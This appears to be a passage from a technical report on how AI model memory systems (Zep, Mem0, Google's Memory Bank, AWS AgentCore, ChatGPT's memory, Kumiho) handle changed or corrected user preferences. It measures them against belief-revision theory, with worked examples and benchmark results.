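If a memory contains both "vegetarian" and "eats meat" without dates, the system would have to repair the contradiction before it could update the memory. Bonanno (2024), in *A Kripke-Lewis semantics for belief update and belief revision*, points out that updating contradictory beliefs leaves them contradictory, whereas revision restores consistency. Update works by carrying forward the situations that the current beliefs allow, and contradictory beliefs don't allow any.

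Bonanno also shows that AGM revision can be seen as a stronger form of update, apart from the rule about separate situations. Tests that omit this rule therefore can't detect a memory that treats every change as a correction. Detecting one requires three runs. Two start from memories that specify both diet and drinking, "vegetarian, drinks" and "eats meat, teetotal". The third starts from the friend's either/or remark. After each run records that the user has stopped drinking, the third memory should contain only what the other two have in common.

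For most preference memories, revision and update differ less than this example suggests, because few users describe themselves in either/or statements and the two methods can agree when the memory allows only one possible situation. The choice between them matters more for what the memory implies about the past and for entries the system derived from other entries.

### When news about the present reveals the past

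Not everyone accepts the postulates for update. Herzig and Rifi, in *Propositional belief base update and minimal change*, examined ten concrete update operations and found that the majority violated most of the postulates. They argued that all but one of the violated postulates were undesirable. *A knowledge-based framework for belief change, part II* (1994) concludes that update depends on several strong assumptions that may limit its use in AI.

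In *Belief Update Revisited*, Lang objects to the rule that each possible situation must be updated separately, which most critics accept. In Lang's example, an observer knows that exactly one of Alice and Bob is in the office, then sees Bob leave. Bob must have been inside, so Alice wasn't, and presumably she still isn't. Update can't reach this conclusion because it has to carry forward the possibility that Alice was in the office and Bob wasn't.

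The teetotal example has the same structure. "I've just stopped drinking" implies that the user used to drink. The friend said that exactly one of the two descriptions was true, so the user was vegetarian, and people who give up alcohol usually keep their diet. The assistant should conclude that the user is now both vegetarian and teetotal, but under update, it can't conclude that the user is vegetarian.

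The problem can also arise over several messages. Suppose a user who is vegetarian and teetotal says on Tuesday, "I've given one of those up", and on Wednesday mentions drinking a glass of wine with dinner. The user has evidently given up being teetotal and is still vegetarian. If the assistant updates its memory with "drinks alcohol", it again cannot tell whether the user is still vegetarian.

Lang concludes that Katsuno and Mendelzon's update operation describes the effect of an action rather than an observation. Updating on "the user is teetotal" models an action that makes the user teetotal, whatever their habits were, and gives no information about those habits. Users' messages are almost always reports, so update suits few of them, even though Katsuno and Mendelzon's distinction between changes and corrections is sound. Almeida and Casals describe a similar division in planning systems,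 where update operators and other formalisms track the effects of actions, and AGM-style revision handles sensing and communication.

Dates offer a way out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Katsuno and Mendelzon themselves proposed attaching a time to each sentence. Lang argues that revision can then deal with a changing world, because AGM theory needs only the language to stay fixed, and "vegetarian in January" doesn't stop being true in June. The memory also needs an assumption that diets and habits normally persist. If the friend's remark was about January, three messages in June lead to three different conclusions:

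| Message in June | What it says about each date | Conclusion about diet in June |
|---|---|---|
| "I've been teetotal for years" | teetotal in January and June | eats meat |
| "I've just stopped drinking" | drank in January, teetotal in June | vegetarian |
| "The clinic I'm staying at doesn't allow alcohol" | teetotal in June, nothing about January | open |

Only the clinic message gives the result that update gives.

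On this approach, "I eat meat again" conflicts with the assumption that the user's January diet lasted until June, so the assumption is removed from memory. The record that the user was vegetarian in January stays. S5 conflicts with the record itself. Both cases are ordinary revisions, and whether the new statement is a change or a correction depends on which dates it covers. A developer can therefore date preferences without abandoning the AGM postulates.

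### How Zep stores two timelines

*Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a commercial memory service of the same name that stores dated facts. Its open-source engine, Graphiti, builds a knowledge graph, a network in which nodes stand for people and things and each edge between two nodes holds a fact. For example, "The user is allergic to nuts" is an edge from the user to nuts. Zep also keeps the original messages, called episodes, and links each fact to the messages it was extracted from.

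Every fact has two timelines, an arrangement database designers call bitemporal. Each edge can hold four timestamps: valid_at and invalid_at for when the fact was true in the world, and created_at and expired_at for when the system recorded it and when it marked it as out of date.

When a message arrives, a language model extracts the facts and works out their dates from the wording and the time of the message. The *Facts* page of Zep's documentation gives the example of a message sent on 15 May 2025. "Bob works at Acme" is valid from 15 May, and "Bob started working at Acme one week ago" is valid from 8 May.

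The system then checks whether the new edge duplicates or contradicts existing ones. To find duplicates, it searches only edges between the same two nodes. Contradictory facts, such as "vegetarian" and "eats meat", may involve different nodes, so a language model compares the new edge with existing edges of related meaning. If two facts contradict each other and their periods overlap, the system keeps the old edge but sets its invalid_at to the new edge's valid_at. According to Rasmussen and colleagues, new information always takes priority in this step.

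Suppose the user states S1 on 10 January and says on 5 June, "I eat meat again, I have since April". If the model dates everything correctly, the memory contains these entries:

| Fact | True from | True until | Recorded | Marked out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User is vegetarian | 10 January | 1 April | 10 January | 5 June |
| User is allergic to nuts | 10 January | | 10 January | |
| User eats meat | 1 April | | 5 June | |

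With both timelines, an assistant can answer both what the user ate in May and what its memory listed at the time. The user was eating meat then, but the memory still listed them as vegetarian, which explains why the assistant booked a vegetarian restaurant. A memory with only one timeline can't represent this difference. *LEDGER* (2026), which describes another dated memory, uses a restricted model in which the two times are always the same. If the user mentions a fact two months late, the model treats it as starting on the day they mention it.

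A recorded start date can be later than the real one, though. Someone who says "I'm vegetarian" on 10 January may have been vegetarian for ten years, but Zep dates present-tense facts from the message, so the memory has no record of the user's diet in December.

Dates also help when information arrives out of order. Zep's *Beyond Static Graphs*, which describes an early version of Graphiti, gives the example of someone who says "I divorced Jane last month" and then "I married Jane in August 2005". The marriage is mentioned second, but the system compares when the events happened and marks the marriage as over instead of invalidating the divorce. Similarly, an old email in which the user orders a steak shouldn't override a diet that began afterwards. According to Graphiti's documentation, developers should supply the original document's date for this reason. If they supply the import date,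 the email will appear newer than the diet.

An assistant can give a one-off request an end date when it records it. If the memory records that a steakhouse is fine on Friday and the entry expires that night, it won't affect Saturday's dinner. But plans are easy to misdate. Zep's release note *More accurate fact validity dates* reports that the service now treats plans and promises as valid from when the user states them, instead of from a future date, and no longer marks a fact as invalid because a soft deadline has passed. Developers can also remove a wrong validity date by hand, according to Zep's *Clearing edge timestamps and replacing attributes*.

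### Whether the dates improve answers

Rasmussen and colleagues tested Zep on LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long chat histories, which average about 115,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). For comparison, they also gave the same models the whole history. The table shows the results for the two most relevant question types.

| Model | Question type | Whole history | Zep |
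|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | reasoning about time | 45.1% | 62.4% |
| GPT-4o | facts that had changed | 78.2% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | reasoning about time | 36.5% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | facts that had changed | 76.9% | 74.4% |

Zep helped much more with reasoning about time than with facts that had changed, and the smaller model did slightly worse on changed facts with Zep than without it. Rasmussen and colleagues suggest that less capable models may need help understanding the dates. The models are old, and the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the dates, because Zep also cut the text the model had to read to about 1,600 tokens, which could account for most of the improvement.

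Dates also help only if retrieval uses them. *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) criticises Zep for storing time but ignoring it in searches. A search for a restaurant could then return both "user is vegetarian" and "user eats meat", and the model would have to identify which period had ended. According to Graphiti's documentation, searches return current facts by default, and a filter can limit results to facts valid on a given date. The default suits an assistant booking dinner, but answering "What did I use to order?" also requires entries that have ended.

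### When the user doesn't say which it is

Words like "again", "anymore" and "since" suggest that a user is reporting a change, while "never" and "scratch that" suggest a correction. Many statements include no such clue. If a user who once said "I like spicy food" now says "I don't like spicy food", their taste may have changed, or the system may have misunderstood them the first time.

Graphiti's rule for contradictions fits changes better than corrections. Suppose the user says S5 in July, and the model extracts "user dislikes spicy food" and dates it from the message. The system closes the old entry in July and so records that the user liked spicy food until then. To avoid this, the model would have to date the dislike from before S2. The old entry would then end no later than it started, which amounts to saying that it was never true. The early version of Graphiti also reworded closed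 facts, so that "Maria works as a junior manager" became "Maria used to work as a junior manager". This rewording suits S4, since the user used to be vegetarian, but not S5, in which the user denies having liked spicy food in the past.

The same early version could handle an explicit correction, at least when only a date was wrong. When someone said they had bought an iPhone in July, then said "Oh, scratch that" and changed the month to August, the system replaced the date.

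*TOKI* (Wang, 2026) describes a system with the opposite weakness. It treats two facts as contradictory if they give different values for the same attribute of the same subject and the periods when they are true overlap. The system keeps one fact, ends the period during which the other counts as recorded, and moves that other fact to an audit log that ordinary searches skip. In Wang's example, a patient's medication is listed as penicillin from March, and a later entry lists amoxicillin. This procedure is right if the penicillin entry was a mistake. But if the patient switched drugs in April and nobody had entered an end date for penicillin, an ordinary search for the March medication would miss penicillin, which would remain only in the audit log.

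Two timelines can represent both a change and a correction, provided the system closes the right one. For a change, the system ends the period in which the old fact was true. For a correction, it withdraws the old fact for every date and keeps only a record that it once stored it. The system can't tell from the storage alone whether an update is a change or a correction.

Rereading a source causes a related problem. *When Old Facts Return* (2026) studies this case and points out that the time a system takes in a fact may differ from the time the world changed. If, after S4, the assistant rereads a profile from January, "vegetarian" may look like the latest information, and a system that prioritizes new information would revert the user's recorded diet. The paper concludes that a table of current values isn't enough when the inputs don't distinguish a change from an observation.

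A misreading does the most damage through derived entries. Suppose the memory contains two entries derived from "vegetarian": "needs a vegetarian meal on flights" and "couldn't eat the beef at the March conference dinner". After S4, the entry about flights should end on the same date as the diet, but the one about the dinner should stay because it is still true. If the user had instead said "I was never vegetarian, that's my partner", both entries should be removed.

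The same choice can affect what the assistant recommends today. Suppose it inferred from "I like spicy food" that the user can tolerate very hot dishes. If the user has since gone off spicy food, they may still tolerate it, but if they never liked it, the assistant no longer has that reason to think they can.

Zep links messages to facts, which makes it easier to find the entries that need attention, and it records which message invalidated a fact. According to Zep's *Migrate from Mem0*, deleting a message also removes data derived only from it. Summaries are harder to manage because when Zep passes search results to the model, it attaches validity dates to individual facts but not to its summaries of people and things. A summary such as "vegetarian with a nut allergy who likes spicy food" doesn't show which parts are out of date until the system rewrites it.

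When it's unclear whether a user's preference has changed or was recorded wrongly, the assistant can reasonably treat it as a change by default. The old entry stops affecting recommendations in either case, and a later correction can still remove it from the history. But if other entries depend on the old one, the assistant should ask, "Have you stopped liking spicy food, or did you never like it?"

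## The case for simple rules and the model's own judgement

Zep already relies on a language model to date facts and spot contradictions, and many engineers think the model may as well make the remaining decisions. They give it a short rule, such as "prefer the most recent statement", and let it work out how the rule applies to what the user said.

Advocates of simple rules argue that no theory of belief change can process "Book a steakhouse for Friday, my boss is choosing" until something turns it into statements that are true or false. In a working system, a language model does that. If the model misreads the sentence, a memory that satisfies every postulate will still store the mistake. The model also has background knowledge that a logic lacks. AWS's *Building smarter AI agents* gives the example of a user who mentions a shellfish allergy in January and says in March that they can't eat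 shrimp. A logical system would connect the two only if someone had given it the rule that shrimp are shellfish, and it would need a great many rules like that.

Belief revision also requires a plausibility order, which the developer must supply. A language model can guess from its training text that diets change more often than allergies do. It also tolerates contradictions better than classical logic does, because it can pick the likelier of two conflicting entries or ask the user.

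The model's judgement is not guaranteed to be consistent. It may choose differently when the same conflict is worded differently, and its choices may not fit any single ranking. Engineers who rely on it are betting that these lapses will cause less trouble than a formal system, which would still need the model to read the user's messages.

### Deciding when a statement arrives

*Mem0* (2025) describes a memory service in which a language model chooses between four commands: ADD, UPDATE, DELETE and NOOP. The paper reports two model calls, one to extract candidate facts from the conversation and one to compare them with the stored entries and choose the commands. If a user says "Forget what I said about spicy food", the model can use DELETE to remove the entry without replacing it. For "I eat meat again", it could UPDATE the diet entry, or DELETE it and ADD a new one.

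Memory Bank, Google Cloud's service, groups entries by scope, a label that usually identifies the user. It extracts information on a list of topics, then compares it with the existing entries in the same scope and reports what happened to each entry:

- CREATED means that no existing entry covered the idea.
- UPDATED means that an existing entry covered similar ideas. Its text may change or stay the same.
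- DELETED means that the entry contradicted the new information.

After S4, Memory Bank should therefore delete "vegetarian" and create "eats meat". It keeps revisions showing how an entry's text has changed, but a request for a deleted entry returns an error.

Developers can use the scope to prevent a passing remark from changing a lasting preference. If they add a session's ID to the scope, Memory Bank compares new information only with entries from that session, so a steakhouse booking can't delete the entry about the user's diet. But "I eat meat again" can't correct that entry either if the user says it in such a session. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Memory Bank* also describes giving entries an expiry time, after which the service deletes them.

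AWS's AgentCore retrieves the stored entries most similar to a new one and asks a model to choose ADD, UPDATE or NO-OP. It instructs the model to avoid pointless changes, so "loves pizza" and "likes pizza" count as the same information. If the new information contradicts an entry, AgentCore uses the more recent statement and marks the old entry INVALID instead of deleting it. In AWS's example, when a customer's budget rises from $500 to $750, the memory holds an active entry for $750 and an inactive one for $500. If this process keeps failing, AgentCore stores the new entry anyway, which avoids losing information but may leave a contradiction.

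AgentCore compares a new entry only with entries of the same type. It processes preferences and general facts separately, so if it records "vegetarian" as a preference in January and "eats meat" as a fact in June, the model that resolves conflicts never receives them together. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory now supports strictly consistent metadata for long-term memory* (2026) announced another way to separate entries. Developers can attach labels that the model can't alter, and AgentCore never merges entries whose labels differ. An application could use these labels to keep medical facts apart from tastes. But each label applies to everything AgentCore extracts from a message, so S1's diet and allergy would get the same one.

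AWS tested its preference memory on PrefEval, a benchmark that checks whether a system applies a user's preferences across 21 sessions. The memory scored 79%, and a baseline with the full conversation history scored 51%. On two benchmarks of factual recall, AWS's memory for facts scored lower than the baseline, with 73.6% against 75.2% on one and 70.6% against 77.7% on the other. Extracting short entries seems to help a model apply preferences, but it also seems to lose some factual detail. The results don't isolate the effect of the rule that recent information takes priority.

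### An order of precedence

The context_personalization notebook in OpenAI's Cookbook, a collection of example programs, builds a travel assistant. According to Stas in Ops' *OpenAI Guide to Context Personalization* (2026), when preferences conflict, the user's latest message takes priority over notes from the current session, which take priority over lasting settings. A summary by heriver, *State Management with Long-Term Memory Notes using OpenAI Agents SDK*, divides the lasting settings in two, ranking long-term notes above the defaults in the user's profile.

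This gives the developer a simple ranking without having to consider every possible situation. It ranks statements by source and, within each list of notes, by date. It doesn't rank them by subject, so a casual remark about an allergy overrides a long-term note about it as easily as a remark about seats overrides a seat preference.

Khan's *AI Agent 的全栈上下文工程*, a Chinese tutorial whose code closely follows the notebook, shows how the rule works in a conversation. The assistant starts with a note that the user usually prefers aisle seats. The user says, "Remember that I am vegetarian", and then asks for a window seat "this time" so they can sleep. The assistant saves both as session notes and marks the window seat as applying only to this trip.

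When the session ends, a model merges the session notes into the long-term ones. It is instructed to keep only durable information, drop notes with phrases like "this trip", remove duplicates, and keep the more recently dated note when two conflict. In Khan's run, the model added "User is vegetarian" to the long-term notes, kept the aisle seat preference, and dropped the window seat one.

The steakhouse request is a harder test because it contains no phrase like "this time". The model has to infer from "Friday" and "my boss is choosing" that the request is temporary, which is the sort of judgement engineers expect of it. If it does, the diet stays in the long-term notes and the steakhouse request lasts only for the session.

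The merging step carries a separate risk. In Khan's code, the model returns a complete new list of long-term notes, and the program replaces the old list with it after checking only that the reply is a list. If the model omits the note about the nut allergy, that note is lost without any command to delete it.

### How ChatGPT keeps its memory current

OpenAI's *Dreaming* (June 2026) describes a system that relies even more on the model's judgement. ChatGPT's original memory, launched in April 2024, was a list of notes saved only during conversations, usually after a strong cue such as an instruction to remember something. OpenAI found that these notes went stale. In April 2025 it added "dreaming", a background process that builds memories from the user's past chats, and the 2026 system relies on a more capable version.

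The new system rewrites its memories as time passes. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. The user doesn't have to report coming home, so the system must detect that an entry has expired even when no statement contradicts it. The AGM postulates don't cover this case, because they describe what happens when new information arrives.

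Users can read and correct a summary of these memories, though OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* says it may leave out details. Where the option is available, users can return to the older list of separate saved notes. Neither the post nor the help page gives a rule for choosing between conflicting statements, so a user who says "I eat meat again" can see the result but can't predict it from a published procedure.

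Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's results for the 2025 and 2026 systems:

| What OpenAI measured | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Following preferences | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Recalling facts | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Staying accurate over time | 52.2% | 75.1% |

The improvement is large, though the 2026 system still failed to follow a preference in more than a quarter of cases. OpenAI illustrates the preference test with a vegetarian who asks for meal suggestions and should get vegetarian ones. A memory system could pass that test and still mishandle a user who has stopped being vegetarian.

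OpenAI says it could offer free users a good enough version of dreaming only after it cut the computation needed to serve them about fivefold. A method that checked each new statement against a user's whole history would have to compete with dreaming on computation.

### Why Mem0 stopped overwriting

In April 2026 Mem0 dropped the two-call design. Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) explains that the call that compared new facts with old ones was slow, that UPDATE sometimes erased an important part of the original fact, and that DELETE sometimes removed something that would have been useful later. The replacement makes a single model call whose only command is ADD. When a user moves from New York to San Francisco, the memory keeps both cities, so the assistant can understand a reference to "your old neighborhood".

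Mem0 gives two more reasons. The model can focus on understanding the conversation instead of comparing it with stored entries, and extraction is faster, typically taking about one second instead of two according to Mem0's *Platform* migration guide. The guide also warns that the number of entries will keep growing. Developers who want fewer can set expiry dates or delete entries themselves.

After the running dialogue, the new memory would contain both "vegetarian" and "eats meat again", as well as both the liking for spicy food and its denial. Mem0 relies on search to put the most relevant and current entries first, and the model that answers the user has to reconcile whatever the search returns.

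Mem0 compared the old and new versions on LongMemEval, the benchmark of long chat histories on which Rasmussen and colleagues tested Zep.

| Question type | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences stated in one session | 76.7% | 96.7% |
| Facts that had changed ("knowledge update") | 79.5% | 93.6% |
| Reasoning about time | 51.1% | 97.0% |
| Facts spread over several sessions | 70.7% | 88.0% |
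| What the user said in one session | 94.3% | 98.6% |
| What the assistant said in one session | 46.4% | 98.2% |
| All questions | 67.8% | 94.4% |

These are excellent results for a memory that never resolves a conflict in storage. But append-only storage can't be credited with all of the improvement, because Mem0 changed several other things in the same release. The old version searched only by similarity of meaning, and the new one combines that score with scores for matching keywords and the names of people, places and things. The new version also stores what the assistant says, which the old one often ignored, and this almost certainly accounts for most of the jump from 46.4% to 98.2%. Mem0 reports no test of the new search with the old overwriting rule, which would have separated the effects of search and storage.

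The preference result also rests on few questions. *MemStrata* (2026), which describes another memory system, lists only 30 preference questions among LongMemEval's 500, so a rise from 76.7% to 96.7% means 29 correct answers instead of 23. Since each question concerns a preference from a single session, the category isn't designed to test what happens when a user's preferences change.

### Weak results on contradictions

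LongMemEval tests changed facts but not contradictions. *Beyond a Million Tokens* (2025) compares nine benchmarks and lists only its own, BEAM, as testing contradiction resolution. BEAM covers ten abilities in conversations of up to ten million tokens. Mem0's new version did much worse on contradictions than on related tasks.

| BEAM question type | 1 million tokens | 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
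| Following preferences | 88.3% | 90.4% |
| Changed facts | 65.0% | 75.0% |
| Reasoning about time | 61.8% | 16.3% |
| Resolving contradictions | 35.7% | 32.5% |

Contradictions were the weakest of the ten categories at one million tokens. Mem0 names reasoning about time, the order of events and combining several sessions as its weakest areas, but that is true only at ten million tokens. Contradictions may have been harder than changed facts because a changed fact usually has a right answer, the latest one, while two contradictory statements may not. Mem0 gives no BEAM scores for its old version, so the figures don't show whether abandoning UPDATE and DELETE made contradictions easier or harder to resolve.

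*Fortunate Recall* (2026) found a similar pattern when it tested Mem0 and its own system on BEAM. Mem0 correctly answered 34 of 70 questions about changed facts, about as many as the paper's system, but only 5 of 70 about contradictions. The paper's system, which sorts memories into eleven types and manages each type differently, correctly answered 29 of the contradiction questions, and 19 when it treated all memories as one type. This suggests that a developer can improve on one general rule by telling the system what kind of fact it is handling.

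*MemStrata* reports better results for leaving conflicts to the reading model. It compares its memory system with plain similarity search on 30 contradiction questions from the one-million-token version of BEAM, using the same model to answer. Plain search scored 74.2% and the memory system 78.8%. With so few questions the difference means little, but both scores are about twice Mem0's. The *MemStrata* and Mem0 tests used different answering models and searches, so they can't rank the systems. They do show that a system can resolve conflicts late without scoring low on contradictions.

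*ATANT v1.1* (2026) objects to using LongMemEval or BEAM to judge a memory system. A model that can read the whole history at once can do well on either benchmark with no memory system at all, so a high score may reflect the model's reasoning rather than how well the system maintains its entries. The objection is weaker for Mem0, which gave its model only about 7,000 tokens per question. Finding the right 7,000 tokens in a history of one million is impressive search, but a good score still wouldn't show that the stored entries were consistent.

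### Resolving conflicts when reading

The argument for waiting is that an assistant has more information when it answers a question than when it stores a statement, including whether the question is about the user's current diet or a former one. Waiting also keeps mistakes reversible, because a better model can later interpret the same entries more accurately.

However, the model can only resolve conflicts between entries that the search returns. In Mem0's open-source version, the results include only entries that the similarity search finds. Matching keywords and names can only move those entries up the list.

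*Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) argues that an append-only memory "rots" as it fills with duplicates, stale advice and contradictions, which crowd out better entries in searches. In *Memory of Memory*, Qin and Lu (2026) add that the system must resolve the same conflict again for every question. When a value had changed several times, as when a user goes from vegetarian to meat-eater to vegan, methods that worked out the current value only when asked were right just 25% of the time. Qin and Lu's system, which works out the current value when new information arrives, was right every time.

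Settling a conflict once, instead of at every request, can change the risk to the user. Suppose a model judges a conflict about a nut allergy correctly 98% of the time, and the user asks for a hundred dinners. If the assistant decides afresh each time, and its errors are independent, it has an 87% chance of getting at least one dinner wrong. If it decides once and stores the answer, that chance falls to 2%, but a wrong answer affects every dinner until someone notices. If nobody does, the expected number of bad dinners is two under either method. An occasional mistake may be preferable to a lasting one when the conflict is about taste, but for an allergy deciding once is much safer, provided that the user can see and correct the stored answer.

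A memory can settle a conflict when new information arrives and still keep the old value. Qin and Lu's system stores the current value and keeps the one it replaced, along with its source and status. When the researchers made the system accept wrong values, it recovered from all of these errors, while a memory that overwrites recovered from none. AgentCore's INVALID marks work on the same principle. This seems the best arrangement for a preference memory, because it avoids the loss of information that Mem0 objects to in overwriting and also keeps "vegetarian" and "eats meat" from competing in every search.

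It needn't be slow either. *Less Context, More Accuracy* (2026) describes a system that saves each message in under 50 milliseconds without calling a language model, then resolves conflicts later in the background. It uses simple rules for clear cases and calls a model only for ambiguous ones. In such a system, a rule could replace one stated home city with another, while the steakhouse request would go to the model.

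### Where the short rules fall short

Most of the documented rules amount to preferring the newest information. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, warns against relying on that alone, because changes like S4, corrections like S5 and exceptions like S3 need different treatment.

Recency works for S4. The Cookbook's session notes and Memory Bank's scopes can handle S3 by keeping Friday's steakhouse separate from the user's usual diet. These rules handle the correction in S5 less well. AgentCore would mark "likes spicy food" INVALID, just as it marks a budget that has since risen, so its record wouldn't show whether the user's taste changed or the entry was wrong from the start. Memory Bank's deletion suits the correction better, but it also deletes a former diet.

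*Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) also objects that nobody can replay a language model's judgement to find out why it kept one claim and dropped another. It proposes a fixed formula that scores the two claims and keeps both if their scores are close. A developer can trace every decision to the parts of the score. But the formula is for agents that assert different values for the same named item. "Book a steakhouse for Friday" doesn't name an item, so something still has to read the sentence and identify one before the formula can be used.

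Engineers can meet part of the objection by logging the model's inputs and outputs. Khan's code also sets the model's randomness setting to zero when merging notes, so repeated runs are more alike. Neither measure helps much when the company replaces the model.

The short rules are at least easy to amend. AWS lets developers rewrite the instructions for resolving conflicts, so a developer could add one sentence telling the model to treat "I never liked it" as a correction and "I've gone off it" as a change. A formal system would have to make the same distinction, and would need a language model to do so.

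## Which postulates real memory systems satisfy

Few memory systems describe their rules precisely enough to be checked against the postulates. Kumiho, a commercial memory service for AI agents, is an exception. *Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents* (Park, 2026) formally defines Kumiho's operations and offers proofs that they satisfy the basic AGM postulates and Hansson's conditions for stored lists. Three of the proofs fail when checked against those definitions, for reasons that apply to any system that stores preferences as short notes.

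### How Kumiho replaces a belief

Kumiho stores memories in a graph. Each item, such as "color-pref", has a series of versions that cannot be edited. (Park calls these "revisions", but this report uses that word for the operation.) Tags are movable labels that point to versions. Links between versions record that one replaces another, depends on it or derives from it. The belief base consists of the content of every version that has a tag.

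In Park's worked example, a user prefers warm tones, and a decision to use an earth-tone palette depends on that preference. When the user says they prefer cool tones now, Kumiho does three things:

1. It creates a new version of "color-pref" containing "cool tones".
2. It links the new version to the old one as its replacement.
3. It moves the tag "current" to the new version.

"Warm tones" stays in the graph but has lost its tag, so it is no longer in the belief base. A separate operation can then follow the dependency links and report that the palette may need review. The agent decides whether to change the palette.

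To remove a belief without replacing it, Kumiho takes the tag off every version that contains it. It can also mark the whole item as deprecated, which hides it from ordinary searches.

Park claims to prove success, inclusion, vacuity, consistency and extensionality for revision, and relevance and core-retainment for removal. Park deliberately rejects recovery, and leaves superexpansion and subexpansion open because Kumiho has no ranking of beliefs from which to prove them. Park suggests ranking preferences by recency and facts by supporting evidence. A nut allergy mentioned in January would then rank below a remark about chillies from May, unless the system had stored the allergy as a fact.

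### Why warm and cool tones don't conflict

For the proofs, Park treats each stored fact as an atom made up of an item, a field and a value, such as ⟨color-pref, summary, "warm tones"⟩. The atoms are logically independent, so any combination of them can be true together. The proof of consistency relies on this, since it means that no list of atoms can be contradictory.

But then "warm tones" and "cool tones" don't contradict each other either. Under vacuity, adding a statement that contradicts nothing in memory must not remove anything, so Kumiho should keep both. It drops "warm tones", so the paper's own worked example violates vacuity. According to the proof of vacuity, no tag has to move when there is no conflict, but revision as defined always moves the tag. Elsewhere, Park describes a real user whose favourite colour changed from blue to black, and says that vacuity doesn't apply because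 the two beliefs contradict each other. But the consistency proof had ruled out such a contradiction.

The independence assumption has a stranger consequence. For a list B of independent atoms and a new atom p, the two postulates require:

- inclusion: B * p ⊆ B ∪ {p}
- vacuity: B ∪ {p} ⊆ B * p

Together these give B * p = B ∪ {p}, so the only way to satisfy both is to add the new entry and keep all the old ones, as an append-only memory does. Under a literal reading of Park's logic, Mem0's current design satisfies both and Kumiho's does not, and a memory that lists the user as both vegetarian and a meat-eater counts as consistent.

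The Levi identity fails for the same reason, although Park says that it holds. Under the identity, revising by "cool tones" means removing whatever implies "not cool tones", then adding "cool tones". No atom implies the negation of another, so nothing is removed and both preferences end up in memory, whereas Kumiho's direct revision leaves only one.

### Losing the allergy along with the diet

One version can contain several beliefs. Suppose Kumiho stores S1 as a single version containing "vegetarian" and "allergic to nuts". To remove "vegetarian", Kumiho takes the tag off that version, which also removes "allergic to nuts" from the belief base.

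Relevance and core-retainment both forbid this. Each lets a memory drop an entry only if that entry could help imply the belief being removed, and "allergic to nuts" can't help imply "vegetarian" when the atoms are independent. Park concedes in both proofs that restoring the second belief would not restore the first, but then treats the conditions as met because the two beliefs shared a version. The conditions require a logical connection between the beliefs, which storing them together doesn't create. By Park's reasoning, a memory that kept a user's whole profile in one version could delete the profile to remove one entry and still satisfy both conditions.

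Park also makes a smaller error in the formula for relevance, which omits the requirement that makes relevance stricter than core-retainment. As a result, the paper states core-retainment twice.

Revision carries a similar risk. By default Kumiho replaces a whole version, so when one belief changes, the agent has to copy the others into the new version. After S4 the agent must write "eats meat, allergic to nuts". If it writes only "eats meat", the belief base loses the allergy. This violates none of the paper's listed postulates, because the proofs take the new version's content as given.

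*Closing the Feedback Loop* (2026), a paper on how agents learn from experience, cites Kumiho as showing that AGM guarantees are feasible for agent memory. Under the definitions published in March 2026, Kumiho satisfies Success, and it satisfies Inclusion as long as a new version adds nothing but the new statement. It also satisfies Consistency and Extensionality, but only trivially, because its atoms are independent.

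### Two changes that would repair most of this

Park already offers the first change, storing one belief per item, as an option. With this option, removing "vegetarian" removes nothing else, so relevance and core-retainment hold.

The second is an explicit rule that certain items are slots with at most one current value. For diet, the rule would include a formula for every pair of values, such as ¬(vegetarian ∧ eats meat), so ten possible diets need 45 formulas. The system never gives up these formulas, and it treats a new statement as conflicting with the memory if the two can't both be true given the formulas.

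Kumiho's logic can express the rule "at most one active preference per topic", although Park lists it among the things the logic can't express. The logic defined in the paper already has "not" and "and", so it can state the rule one pair of preferences at a time. Falakh and colleagues note that researchers have traditionally tested belief revision in this setting, propositional logic with a finite vocabulary. Park also warns that a richer logic would run into a result by Flouris and colleagues, who proved that description logics, a family of languages for defining categories and their relations, can't satisfy the AGM postulates. That result doesn't apply here, because the rule adds premises to Kumiho's logic without making it any richer.

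With both changes in place, the proofs would need another look:

- Success and inclusion go through as before.
- Vacuity becomes true. If a new value doesn't conflict with the memory, its slot was empty or already held that value, so moving the tag drops nothing.
- Consistency now needs a real argument, and a narrower definition of the belief base. In another of Park's examples, an item's first version keeps the tag "initial" after later versions have replaced it. The paper counts every tagged version as believed, so a diet entry with that tag would leave the user both vegetarian and a meat-eater. Only versions tagged "current" should count.
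- For the Levi identity, removal has to change. At present it looks for versions that contain the unwanted belief. It would have to find entries that imply it, because "vegetarian" now implies "doesn't eat meat".
- Relevance and core-retainment need checking against the new removal step, but only an entry in the same slot can imply the unwanted belief, so only that entry goes.

Superexpansion and subexpansion also hold for statements that fill slots. If a user says "I eat meat again, and I've moved to Leeds", replacing both values at once gives the same list as replacing the diet and then adding the city, as long as the city doesn't conflict with an old one. A statement like "I'm vegetarian or vegan now" doesn't fill a slot, so the system would need another rule for it.

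A developer who wants more assurance than a published proof provides could follow the example of reviser, a project in the proof-checking language Lean. It accepts a new revision operator only with machine-checked proofs that the operator satisfies the postulates.

The repaired memory would still violate C2, Darwiche and Pearl's second postulate, because it keeps the allergy when S4 follows S1, but keeping the allergy is the better outcome. Park says the chain of versions corresponds to Darwiche and Pearl's framework, but the chain lists one item's versions by date, while the framework ranks whole situations by plausibility.

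Slots can also delete information that is still true. If "allergy" is a slot that already holds a nut allergy, "I'm allergic to shellfish" overwrites it. Each allergy needs its own item, so the developer has to work out in advance which attributes can hold several values.

### What 49 passed tests establish

Park also tested the software on 49 scenarios. Each starts with an empty graph, stores some beliefs, revises or removes one, and checks the result against a postulate. All 49 passed. The harder ones include ten revisions of one item in quick succession and long chains of dependent beliefs.

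The tests can pass even though the proofs fail, depending on which cases the tests include. If a vacuity test adds a belief about a new subject, no tag moves and nothing disappears. If a relevance test gives each belief its own item, removing one belief doesn't affect the others. To expose the faults, a tester would have to add a second value to an existing item and apply the paper's definition of conflict, or remove one belief from a version that holds two.

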